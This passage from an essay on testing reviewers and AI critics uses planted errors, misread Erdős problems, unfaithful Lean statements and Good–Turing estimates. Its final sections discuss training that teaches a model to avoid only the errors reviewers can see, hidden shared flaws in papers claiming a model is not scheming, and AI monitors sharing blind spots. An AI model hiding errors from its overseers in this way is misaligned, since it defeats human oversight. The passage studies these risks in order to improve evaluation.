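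Omissions already in the original text can also distort a test's results. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes against the transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that mattered, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. A tester who treated these notes as complete and deleted one fact from each would know about only one omission per note and might count reports of the others as false alarms.

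Something like this may have happened when the researchers ran their two best methods on notes from commercial products. The methods flagged 22% and 44% of the notes in which an earlier review had verified no error, compared with 3% and 6% of the repaired notes. The researchers treat the higher figures as upper limits on the false-alarm rates, because the earlier review may have missed real omissions.

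Testers can partly avoid this problem by adding a consideration to a report instead of deleting one. A tester could show the reading-club report to a mathematics teacher and, if the teacher asked about the lost lessons, have the analysts collect the marks and write a fuller version. The original report would be the test case, with a natural omission that someone has shown to matter, and the fuller version would be the control. Conference papers whose authors added an ablation after review already come in such pairs. This method can cover considerations that the original authors never thought of, but only after someone else has thought of them.

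## Correct answers to the wrong question

Experts could argue about whether the reading-club report is wrong to measure speed instead of understanding. Cases in mathematics are clearer because mathematicians can check a proof step by step. If every step is valid and the proof still doesn't settle the problem, someone must have misstated or misread the problem.

### 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems still listed as open to Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

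Aletheia's verifier, which judges proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then graded these answers. They worked quickly, at the risk of some mistakes, and left 27 answers for specialists to examine closely. The specialists consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

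The team couldn't grade 12 of the 212 answers, for example because the question was open-ended. The other 200 fell into three groups:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| The proof is fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| The proof is valid, but for a misread or misstated problem | 50 |
| The proof is valid and addresses the intended problem | 13 |

Of the last 13, five seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature.

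A reviewer who detected every faulty proof but never checked whether the answer addressed the right problem would reject 137 of the 187 unusable answers, a recall of 73%. But 50 of the 63 answers she accepted (79%) would be unusable, and getting better at checking steps would not help. The 79% is so high partly because Aletheia's verifier had already screened the answers for faulty proofs, which left relatively more misreadings.

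Some of the 50 resulted from copying errors or omissions, either on the website or in Erdős's own writings, that made a problem too easy. Most involved terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can mean either of two ways to combine sequences. To calculate the sixth term, additive convolution uses pairs of numbers that add up to 6, and Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6. A proof that uses the wrong one can be correct but irrelevant to the problem. Bloom's site explains which conventions it follows, but the team had not given Aletheia this information. With those definitions, Aletheia would probably have misread fewer problems.

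Feng and colleagues write that they did not anticipate these difficulties. The longest and hardest part of the project was the last, when they checked whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem.

### Erdős-75 and Erdős-728

Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. As stated on the website, the problem was whether a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ (the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers) can have many points with no lines between them in every large finite piece. More exactly, for any ε above 0, every large enough piece with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) such points.

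Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any finite piece that needs k colours, for k of at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A piece with 65,536 points therefore needs at most seven colours, so at least a seventh of its points share a colour, and no lines join those points. The number of colours rises so slowly with the number of points, n, that the largest group sharing a colour eventually exceeds n^(1−ε).

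This proof is correct, and the website had copied the problem accurately from a paper that Erdős published in 1995. But outside experts told the team that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, although he stated it correctly in two others. Feng and colleagues explain that a stronger version of the problem was missing the condition that the graph must also have only ℵ₁ points. Another of the team's models had produced a solution to the stronger version as printed, and the researchers repaired that solution, but its graph has more than ℵ₁ points. A reviewer could have checked every step of these solutions and compared the problem with the cited paper without finding anything wrong with the question.

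Problem 728 was vague rather than misprinted. The question is how large the gap a + b − n can be for whole numbers a, b and n if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. Without further restrictions, the answer is trivial. If a equals n, the gap is b and both expressions equal n!b!, so the gap can be any size. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, notes that a solver can exclude such cases by requiring a and b to be somewhat smaller than n.

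Sothanaphan also describes how people settled on what the problem meant. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a solution from Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs a computer can check, based on an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The solution resolved one version of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that version. People on the website's forum discussed it and decided to treat the solution as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had agreed on. By 6 January Aristotle had proved that version too, and they then regarded the problem as fully solved.

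### What a proof checker guarantees

Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks whether the proof derives the statement from the definitions and Lean's axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, readers don't have to check its steps, but they still have to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate task, which it calls semantic review.

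*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difference with the basic theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. Applied to the height of a hiking trail, it means that some point on the trail is at least as high as all the others. Suppose two phrases are swapped in the Lean version, so that for every point on the trail, there is some point at least as high. That is true of any trail, because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader could mistake it for a proof of the real theorem. If the Lean version instead fails to exclude the empty set, the statement is false, because a trail with no points has no highest point.

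*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) suggests how common such failures can be when software does the translating. Of 314 statements with accepted Lean proofs, the researchers classified 73.6% as true and non-trivial but estimate that only about 43% captured the original problem. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was that some number greater than 125 equals 129. The 43% estimate is rough because it depends on one person's reading of 45 examples.

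Lean users discussed Aletheia's results in an online thread, *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026). Joseph Myers commented that translating the answers into Lean could help separate the 137 flawed proofs from the 63 valid ones, but would do less to show which of the 63 were interesting. Barreto, who worked on the Aletheia study, had argued for the translation but reported that the team decided against it because someone would have had to verify that each statement was right.

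### Misstated problems

Google DeepMind also runs Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical problems written in Lean for people and AI systems to solve. By autumn 2026 it contained 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) classify 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. Contributors have since corrected them.

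| Source of the mistake | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's grammar | 9 | A misplaced bracket |
| How Lean represents objects | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" ruled out every polynomial, because Lean also counts the zeros beyond the last term |
| Translation of the content | 140 | The Lean version left out a condition that was in the source |
| Unstated conventions | 23 | The source left out a condition that experts take for granted |
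| Repetition in the literature | 15 | A typo changed the problem |
| The original text | 1 | Erdős-728 |

In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the source was clear and the mistake arose in translation. Only 16 came from errors in the source, but the true share may be larger, because source errors are harder to notice when the Lean statement agrees with the source.

Human reviewers with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution, but they miss some errors. Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements they had released as a test for AI systems and found 14 that were unfaithful, which they regard as a minimum. Three were weaker than the intended claim and four were impossible to prove. The other seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as difficult.

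AI provers find some of the misstatements by accident. Google DeepMind regularly has its prover AlphaProof try to prove or disprove the problems, and people who inspect its successes mostly find that the problem was misstated. A surprising proof is a sign of a misstatement, much as uneven starting scores could be a sign of biased allocation in the reading-club trial. But a misstated problem that is still hard to solve may produce no such sign.

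AI critics can also find misstatements by reading. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed each statement in depth. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean statements. For another seven papers, the models found that the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as printed, although most of these omissions were trivial. One theorem's upper bound on a positive number is a multiple of log ℓ, so the bound fails when ℓ is 1 and log ℓ is zero.

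This is strong evidence that current AI models can catch natural misstatements that experts have missed. The conditions were favourable, though, because the models had the original paper and clear instructions to compare the two statements.

### Major theorems with Lean proofs

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first proof has about 230,000 lines of Lean and the second about 17 million.

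With Lean, nobody has to search 17 million lines for a faulty step. But people still need to confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. They also have to check the definitions the statement relies on.

OpenAI used a Navier–Stokes statement that was already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes. It matches part of the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, but that part allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem because they assume it makes no difference. Liu considers the version with a force less interesting and says experts expect it to be much easier. The proof settles a version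 of the problem in the official text, but mathematicians can still disagree about whether it is the one they most wanted settled. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof that solutions can break down without a force too, but they did not release its numerical part with it.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof published alongside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The faulty proof claims that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The conclusion is still true, and ChatGPT produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). If a tester had planted the wrong factors, a reviewer who relied on the Lean version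 would have missed them.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They say the Lean proof can't be used to confirm the written proof, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

### Planting a misreading

Once someone has identified a misreading, a tester can plant it, most easily in a Lean statement by deleting a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is". Unlike the framing flaw in the reading-club report, such edits meet the conditions for planting, because they are small and the source provides an answer key. *Fyan* (2026) describes a known-answer test of this kind, in which AI auditors judge 300 Lean statements, half of them inconsistent with their source.

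A tester can also keep a valid proof and pair it with a different problem. Aletheia's 50 valid proofs for the wrong problems could be used this way. The tester would show a reviewer one of these proofs with the intended problem, and use the experts' explanation of the misreading as the answer key. She could include the 13 proofs that address the intended problem as controls, to measure false alarms. She could also make more cases by taking any problem with two accepted readings and pairing it with a valid proof for the unintended one. This is much easier than rewriting a whole report to be consistently about reading speed, because the proof is already consistent.

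The reviewer's instructions would affect the score. If the tester asks whether a proof addresses the intended problem, she gives away the type of error. She would learn more by asking for a general review and mixing correct solutions to misread problems with faulty proofs, so that the reviewer has to think of checking the problem unprompted.

### Knowing what the question was for

A reviewer may need information from outside the text to catch a misreading. In *Prove2Me* (2026), an AI agent translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics so that a person can compare it with the source. The comparison could expose a missing condition, but it would not have helped with Erdős-75, where the source itself was wrong. The reviewer would have needed to check Erdős's other papers or consult someone who knew why he had asked the question. When Browning and colleagues were unsure what a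 theorem meant, they wrote to the paper's authors, but this was not possible with Erdős because he died in 1996.

AI reviewers may also share the misunderstanding they are supposed to catch. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating textbooks into Lean, gives this as a reason for having a human expert make the final decision on whether a statement is faithful.

If an old problem posed by a leading mathematician has a three-line solution, he may have meant something harder. This clue probably helped the people who first graded Aletheia's answers. They passed only 27 to the specialists, although 63 were valid, so they must have set aside at least 36 valid proofs, presumably because many of the misread problems were trivial. But a reviewer can't rely on this clue, because some of Aletheia's five new solutions addressed the intended problems and were still, according to Feng and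 colleagues, no harder than exercises for graduate students.

Whether success on planted misreadings carries over to undiscovered ones depends on how the reviewer succeeds. A reviewer who has learned that "convolution" has two meanings will catch that misreading but be no better prepared for the next ambiguous term. Routinely trying extreme cases, such as a = n in problem 728, can reveal misstatements that no tester has listed. Browning and colleagues suggested in their instructions that the AI models check special cases, and the models then found errors that nobody had known about. A reviewer who always looks up earlier versions of a problem could also have caught the flaw in Erdős-75. A tester can measure these habits with planted misreadings if she varies the misreadings enough that reviewers can't rely on memorised examples.

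The tester also has to think of planting misreadings. The Aletheia team did not foresee how much trouble misreadings would cause, but Myers thought the limits of formal checking were fairly clear to people who work with Lean. A tester who had consulted such people in December 2025 might well have included misread problems in her catalogue.

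## Kinds of error that nobody has thought of

A tester can learn about more kinds of error by asking people who have come across them, but nobody can tell her about a kind that no one has thought of, so she can't plant it. She may still be able to find out whether such errors are likely to exist, how a reviewer reacts to the unexpected, and how often new kinds turn up.

### Theories that scientists missed

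The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a similar problem about scientific theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is on their list. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of their time about as well as the theories they accepted. Later scientists thought of these alternatives and came to prefer them. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too. He recommends relying on the predictions of today's most fundamental theories without believing that the theories are true.

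One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that cells all over the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might instead resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

A reviewer who looks for every known kind of error in a report, finds none and calls the report sound is also reasoning by elimination. A tester does the same when she plants errors of every kind she knows and calls a critic reliable because it catches them all.

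Whether today's scientists are also missing serious alternatives depends largely on why past scientists missed them. In a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Stanford blames the human mind, which he considers poorly suited to exhausting the serious possibilities. Today's scientists have the same kind of mind as Darwin. But Sample, in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, notes that critics attribute the failures to those scientists' circumstances, which change over time.

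*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* replies instead that the history shows, at most, that people are bad at noticing alternatives when there are some, not that there are any in a particular field today. Evidence that scientists have run out of alternatives might come from theories that stay the same for a very long time while people try hard to replace them. Today's scientists might not live to see it, like masons who start work on a cathedral. Testers don't have to wait as long, because they can collect hundreds of natural errors and see whether new kinds keep appearing.

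Other replies concern the choice of historical examples in the pessimistic induction, an older argument that resembles Stanford's. It holds that many successful theories turned out to be false, so today's probably are too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes several of these replies. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that scientists still accepted 72% and had abandoned 15%. Ludwig Fahrbach argued that the usual examples of failed theories come from the first 5% of all scientific work, because science has grown so quickly. Brad Wray answered that people could have argued the same way in 1890 or 1950, and that the theories they trusted then did not survive.

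A tester who studies past errors has the same difficulty. Famous blunders are not a random sample, but the errors in a recent sample may all look familiar only because the unfamiliar ones have not been found yet.

Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, also applies Stanford's reasoning to philosophy. Philosophers have often failed to think of objections that later philosophers raised, so if past oversights are a reason to doubt scientific theories, they are also a reason to doubt Stanford's conclusion. Similarly, every method of checking work might miss errors that nobody has thought of, so that possibility alone is no reason to prefer another method to planted errors. It would be more useful to know how many such errors there are.

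### "Something else"

Philosophers who use probability to weigh theories can include a catch-all hypothesis, which covers any explanation missing from their list. Suppose a reviewer considers why the reading club's pupils gained 10 more words a minute than the others. She gives a 30% probability to the club having taught them to read better, 20% to luck in the lottery, 20% to mistakes in entering the scores, and 30% to the catch-all, "something else". Further checks rule out luck and data entry. She divides their 40 percentage points between the other two explanations in proportion to their probabilities, which raises each to 50%.

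*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses this calculation to show what follows if Stanford is right. If the catch-all starts out as probable as the best theory, eliminating every named rival can't raise the best theory's probability above 50%. Only evidence against the catch-all could do that, and such evidence is hard to get because "something else" makes no definite predictions.

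Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows where the trouble comes in. Let E be the evidence, H₁ to Hₖ the hypotheses on the list and C the catch-all. Then

P(H₁|E) = P(E|H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E|H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E|Hₖ)P(Hₖ) + P(E|C)P(C)].

To work this out, we need P(E|C), the probability of the evidence if the truth is something that nobody has listed. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem in a 1962 discussion, which Deborah Mayo typed out in *G.A. Barnard* (2014). Leonard Savage had proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else", whose probability he thought was usually very small. Barnard asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". The question has no answer, because "something else" might be a penny with two heads or one with two tails.

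Savage had already admitted that a question can hide possibilities. Someone who asks for the melting point of the metal californium assumes that it melts, when it might turn straight into vapour. Similarly, someone who asks how many words a minute the club added assumes that the software counted only words pupils had read.

Dennis Lindley was content to calculate probabilities on the condition that there was nothing new, leaving a small probability, ε, for other hypotheses. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1. Egon Pearson joked that Bayesians start by knowing that their probabilities are conditional, and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". People can do the same with a planted-error score if they quote a recall of 90% without saying that it applies only to the kinds of error the tester planted.

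Even a very small ε can matter. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) argue this about implausible theories in general in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*. Suppose the reviewer of the reading-club report gives "something else" only 1%. She then learns that the software credited pupils with lines that a teacher had heard them skip, which had one chance in 1,000 under every explanation on her list. Someone suggests that the software had learned the passage and was filling in words, which would make the result almost certain. If she assigns the whole 1% to this explanation, its probability rises to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%.

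The example also suggests how a reviewer can catch an error of an unknown kind. Before she learns about the software's behavior, she can see that the result is very unlikely under every explanation she has, so she can report that something is wrong even if she can't say what.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Engineers have the same problem when they test machines for faults. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet, between two Hawaiian islands. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines why Boeing's tests had not revealed the danger.

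Boeing had designed the fuselage so that any tear would stay small. Metal straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square and were supposed to redirect a crack so that the skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches because engineers expected a broken engine blade to cause the worst damage.

To test this, they planted damage by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. In another test, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number it was designed for, without producing any major cracks.

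The damage to Flight 243 began as tiny cracks around the rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. On this aircraft, the cracks around a row of neighbouring rivets suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches, and the straps did not contain it. The aircraft was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air, and poor bonding had let salt water between the sheets of metal. The pressure test had used a new fuselage that was properly bonded and dry.

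Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a false assumption that people had good reasons to hold. He contrasts it with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident, in which several minor faults happen to coincide. The same coincidence is unlikely to recur, and engineers learn little from it. A false assumption, however, can go on causing accidents until someone discovers it. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months because stress had built up at the corners of their square windows. The first fell into the sea, and investigators couldn't work out the cause until after the second.

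Errors of this sort are no longer unanticipated once someone discovers them. After Flight 243, engineers revised their ideas about metal fatigue and fuselage life, and they could now plant a row of joined-up cracks in a test.

It's debatable whether Flight 243 was unforeseeable. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, which the airline disputed, and Downer accepts that some readers will prefer a more conventional explanation. Engineers also knew about most of the contributing factors, including flaws in some early 737s that made the skin crack. They could have tested an old, badly bonded fuselage in salty air, but they had no particular reason to choose that combination over countless others. A tester may likewise know every part of an error without having thought of combining them.

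Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist, whatever readers decide about this one, because even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain. He doesn't claim they are common. He expects more of them in highly innovative designs, and notes that aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composites because they had decades of experience with aluminium. By the same reasoning, a catalogue of errors drawn from many earlier reading trials should be fairly complete for another reading trial, but less complete for one that uses speech-recognition software for the first time.

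### A gorilla in a lung scan

Inspectors could have looked at the cracks in the Flight 243 aircraft without understanding the danger. Reviewers can also overlook things they would understand at once if they noticed them. Testers can measure this by planting something the reviewer doesn't expect.

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In the last set they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training who took the same test. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

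The testers knew about the gorilla, even though the reviewers didn't expect it, so this is an ordinary planted-error test with a planted item unrelated to the reviewer's task. A real reviewer would have little reason to look for gorillas, and missing one doesn't harm a patient. *The invisible breast cancer* describes a more realistic version. Fifty radiologists searched scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a 9.1 cm breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the nodes. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of problems, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the nodes.

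Hults and colleagues note that the follow-up participants had a list of problems they might find, so they knew to look for both. Radiologists can evidently recognise a large breast mass, but many don't notice one while looking for something else. Telling reviewers which kinds of error to expect may therefore raise their scores considerably.

Neither the radiologists' experience nor their success at finding nodules predicted whether they would notice the mass. If reviewers of papers are similar, a high score on expected errors is weak evidence that they will catch unexpected ones. But with only 50 radiologists and one scan containing surprises, the researchers could have missed a moderate link. Hults and colleagues also cite an analysis of 74 groups of participants, which found little sign that people with greater cognitive ability are better at noticing the unexpected. Experience does seem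 to help in some settings. In a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers.

People can take this kind of test only once, because anyone who has noticed one gorilla, or heard about it afterwards, will look for another. In one study, students viewed radiographs, three of which contained a gorilla, so those who spotted the first could watch for the others. But a tester can repeat the same surprise with an AI model that keeps no memory between sessions, provided the test was not in its training data.

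Testers can put surprises in text as well as in images. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave doctors four written radiology reports to interpret. One report contained either an examination finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. A tester could similarly add a sentence to the reading-club report about pupils who took the second reading test before the first. A reviewer who objects shows that she pays attention to more than the usual kinds of error, but she may still miss an error that she wouldn't understand, like the cracks in the aircraft.

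### Counting the kinds seen only once

A tester can also estimate how often new kinds of error will appear without knowing what they are. I. J. Good, who took part in the 1962 discussion with Barnard and Savage, published the method in 1953. He credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking.

The tester collects n natural errors and sorts them into kinds. If f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the collection, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next error will be of a new kind is

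f₁/n.

Suppose a researcher has collected 200 natural errors, and 10 kinds occur only once. The estimate is 10/200, so about 5% of further errors will be of a kind she has not collected.

To see why this works, she can remove one error at a time from the collection, check whether the remaining 199 include another of its kind, and put it back. She will find no other in exactly 10 of the 200 cases, because only 10 errors are the sole example of their kind. If the next error comes from the same source, it should be of a new kind about as often.

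The estimate is rough when few kinds occur only once. Here, chance alone could move it by at least three percentage points in either direction. It also applies only to the near future, since the rate should fall as the tester adds new kinds to her collection. And it doesn't measure how much damage the errors do, so the 5% could include the most serious ones.

The estimate still makes a planted-error score more informative. Suppose the tester can plant every kind of error in her collection, and these kinds should cover about 95% of natural errors. If the reviewer catches 90% of the planted errors, overall recall is between 85.5% and 90.5%, depending on how many errors of new kinds the reviewer catches. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as natural ones of the same kind.

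But if she can build only the kinds that make up 60% of the errors, the range is 54% to 94%. In this example, known kinds that are too hard to build create far more uncertainty than kinds that nobody has thought of. Testers can reduce that uncertainty by finding better ways to plant the known kinds or by using natural examples of them.

### How finely to sort the errors

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the tester defines a kind. If she describes every error so precisely that no two are alike, each of the 200 is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 100%. If she calls them all "mistakes", the estimate is zero.

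Firsching and colleagues found 291 misstated problems in Formal Conjectures and sorted them by source into six groups. Only one group, mistakes in the original text, had a single member, so the estimate is 1/291, or about 0.3%. But the groups are broad. The largest contains 140 statements that went wrong in translation, and dividing it into missing conditions, swapped phrases and so on might reveal many kinds that occurred only once. People who choose their categories after looking at the errors also tend to avoid categories with only one member, which lowers the estimate.

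Testers of reviewers could sensibly treat two errors as the same kind if reviewers who catch one usually catch the other. A low rate of new kinds would then mean that success on the known kinds would carry over to most future errors. But testers would need results from many reviewers who had read the same work to sort errors this way.

### Estimates in software testing

Marcel Böhme brought these methods to automated software testing in *STADS* (2018). He studied fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme compared the fuzzer to a biologist who collects specimens and records their species. Each input is a specimen, and each part of the code it reaches, or each bug it triggers, can count as a species. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and five species have appeared exactly once, the next input has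 a probability of about five in a million of revealing a new species. An engineer can use this estimate to decide whether to continue fuzzing.

Fuzzing suits the method well because a fuzzer can draw millions of inputs in the same random way. But many fuzzers generate new inputs by altering ones that have already reached new code, so later inputs differ systematically from earlier ones. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that estimates designed for purely random inputs were much too low for these fuzzers, so an engineer who relied on them might stop testing far too early. They developed other estimators that account for this change.

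The work that reviewers check can change even more. A tester might collect 200 errors from reports written by people and then use a critic on reports written by an AI model. The 5% estimate wouldn't apply, because the model may make mistakes that people rarely do, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose. She would need a new sample from the model's own reports, and another if the next model wrote differently.

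### Comparing two reviewers

Another method estimates how many errors remain in a single piece of work, using two reviewers who read it separately. It is the same calculation as the seeding estimate from software, except that the first reviewer's discoveries take the place of the planted errors. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂/m.

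Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, a second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, her 24 are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain.

This assumes that an error the first reviewer finds is no easier for the second to find than any other error. Usually it is easier, because some errors are obvious to everyone. Suppose the work has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 30% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 18 easy errors and 6 hard ones, or 24 errors. They have about 18 in common (20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.3²), so the estimated total is 24 × 24/18 = 32. Together the reviewers have found 30 different errors, so they would conclude that 2 remained, when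 there were 10. The underestimate could be worse for two AI models with similar training, since they may find the same errors difficult.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks the statistics and the other checks the proofs, their lists will overlap very little even if they have found everything. Something similar could happen with general reviews, because reviewers choose what to mention. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised. The formula would therefore put the total at almost four times the number of points the AI reviewer raised. But the human may have noticed many of the AI reviewer's points and not thought them worth including, and some points on either list may be wrong.

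Like the seeding estimate, the two-reviewer estimate leaves out errors that no reviewer can see. If the work with 40 errors contained 20 more that both reviewers were bound to miss, the estimate would still be 40. A third reviewer who also missed those 20 would not change it. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness, because it is based only on errors that someone has found.

The first evidence of an error that nobody has thought of usually comes from outside the review. After the roof of an aircraft tore off, engineers learned how rivet-hole cracks could join up. If every reviewer of the reading-club report trusted the speech-recognition software, the words it invented might go unnoticed until a teacher with a stopwatch counted the words herself.

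## Testing critics when the work exceeds human ability

A teacher with a stopwatch can correct the speech-recognition software because counting words is easy for her. Superhuman work is work whose quality the available human experts cannot judge unaided, so nobody can check it as she does. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a mild example in which a model writes code for human judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. As a stronger example, suppose the school district asks an AI model to plan reading lessons for every pupil, and the model uses a statistical method that none of the district's analysts can follow.

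A tester could still change a total in the plan's summary and see whether a critic notices. But her catalogue lists mistakes that people have made and others have recognised, and the model may make different ones. She would also struggle to plant a conceptual flaw in a method she doesn't understand.

She also can't confirm that the plan was sound before she altered it. This matters less for measuring recall, because she only has to make the plan worse. Reversing a sign in a working formula will nearly always do that, but deleting a condition whose purpose she can't see may only remove something redundant. It matters more for measuring false alarms. If a critic makes ten comments and three match planted errors, nobody can tell whether the other seven are real faults or nonsense, so the share of correct comments could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

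Natural errors become scarce too, because researchers have mostly collected them from withdrawn papers, published corrections and readers' complaints, which all depend on somebody noticing a mistake. If people stop noticing mistakes, a Good–Turing estimate will fall even though the model is still making new kinds of error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect training to make errors even harder for reviewers to find. Developers reward a model for work that human reviewers approve of, so it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose its reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers can see half of them. If training removes 45 of the visible errors and none of the others, 55 remain, and reviewers can see only five. The reports have improved, but a catalogue of the errors that reviewers can see now covers about 9% of all the errors, down from half.

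Some errors may not be in any single report. In another of their examples, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming, and all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten are wrong exactly when the shared theory is false, the chance is 20%. A critic that reads one paper at a time may miss this shared risk, and a tester who plants errors in one paper at a time won't find out whether it does.

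### Shared blind spots

Testers who can't judge a piece of work may ask another AI model to check it, but that helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens.

They built on an earlier measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given each model's accuracy. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 10, and c_exp would be 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If they actually share 55, they are both right on 855 questions and c_obs is 0.91, so k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also treats two different wrong answers as a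 disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

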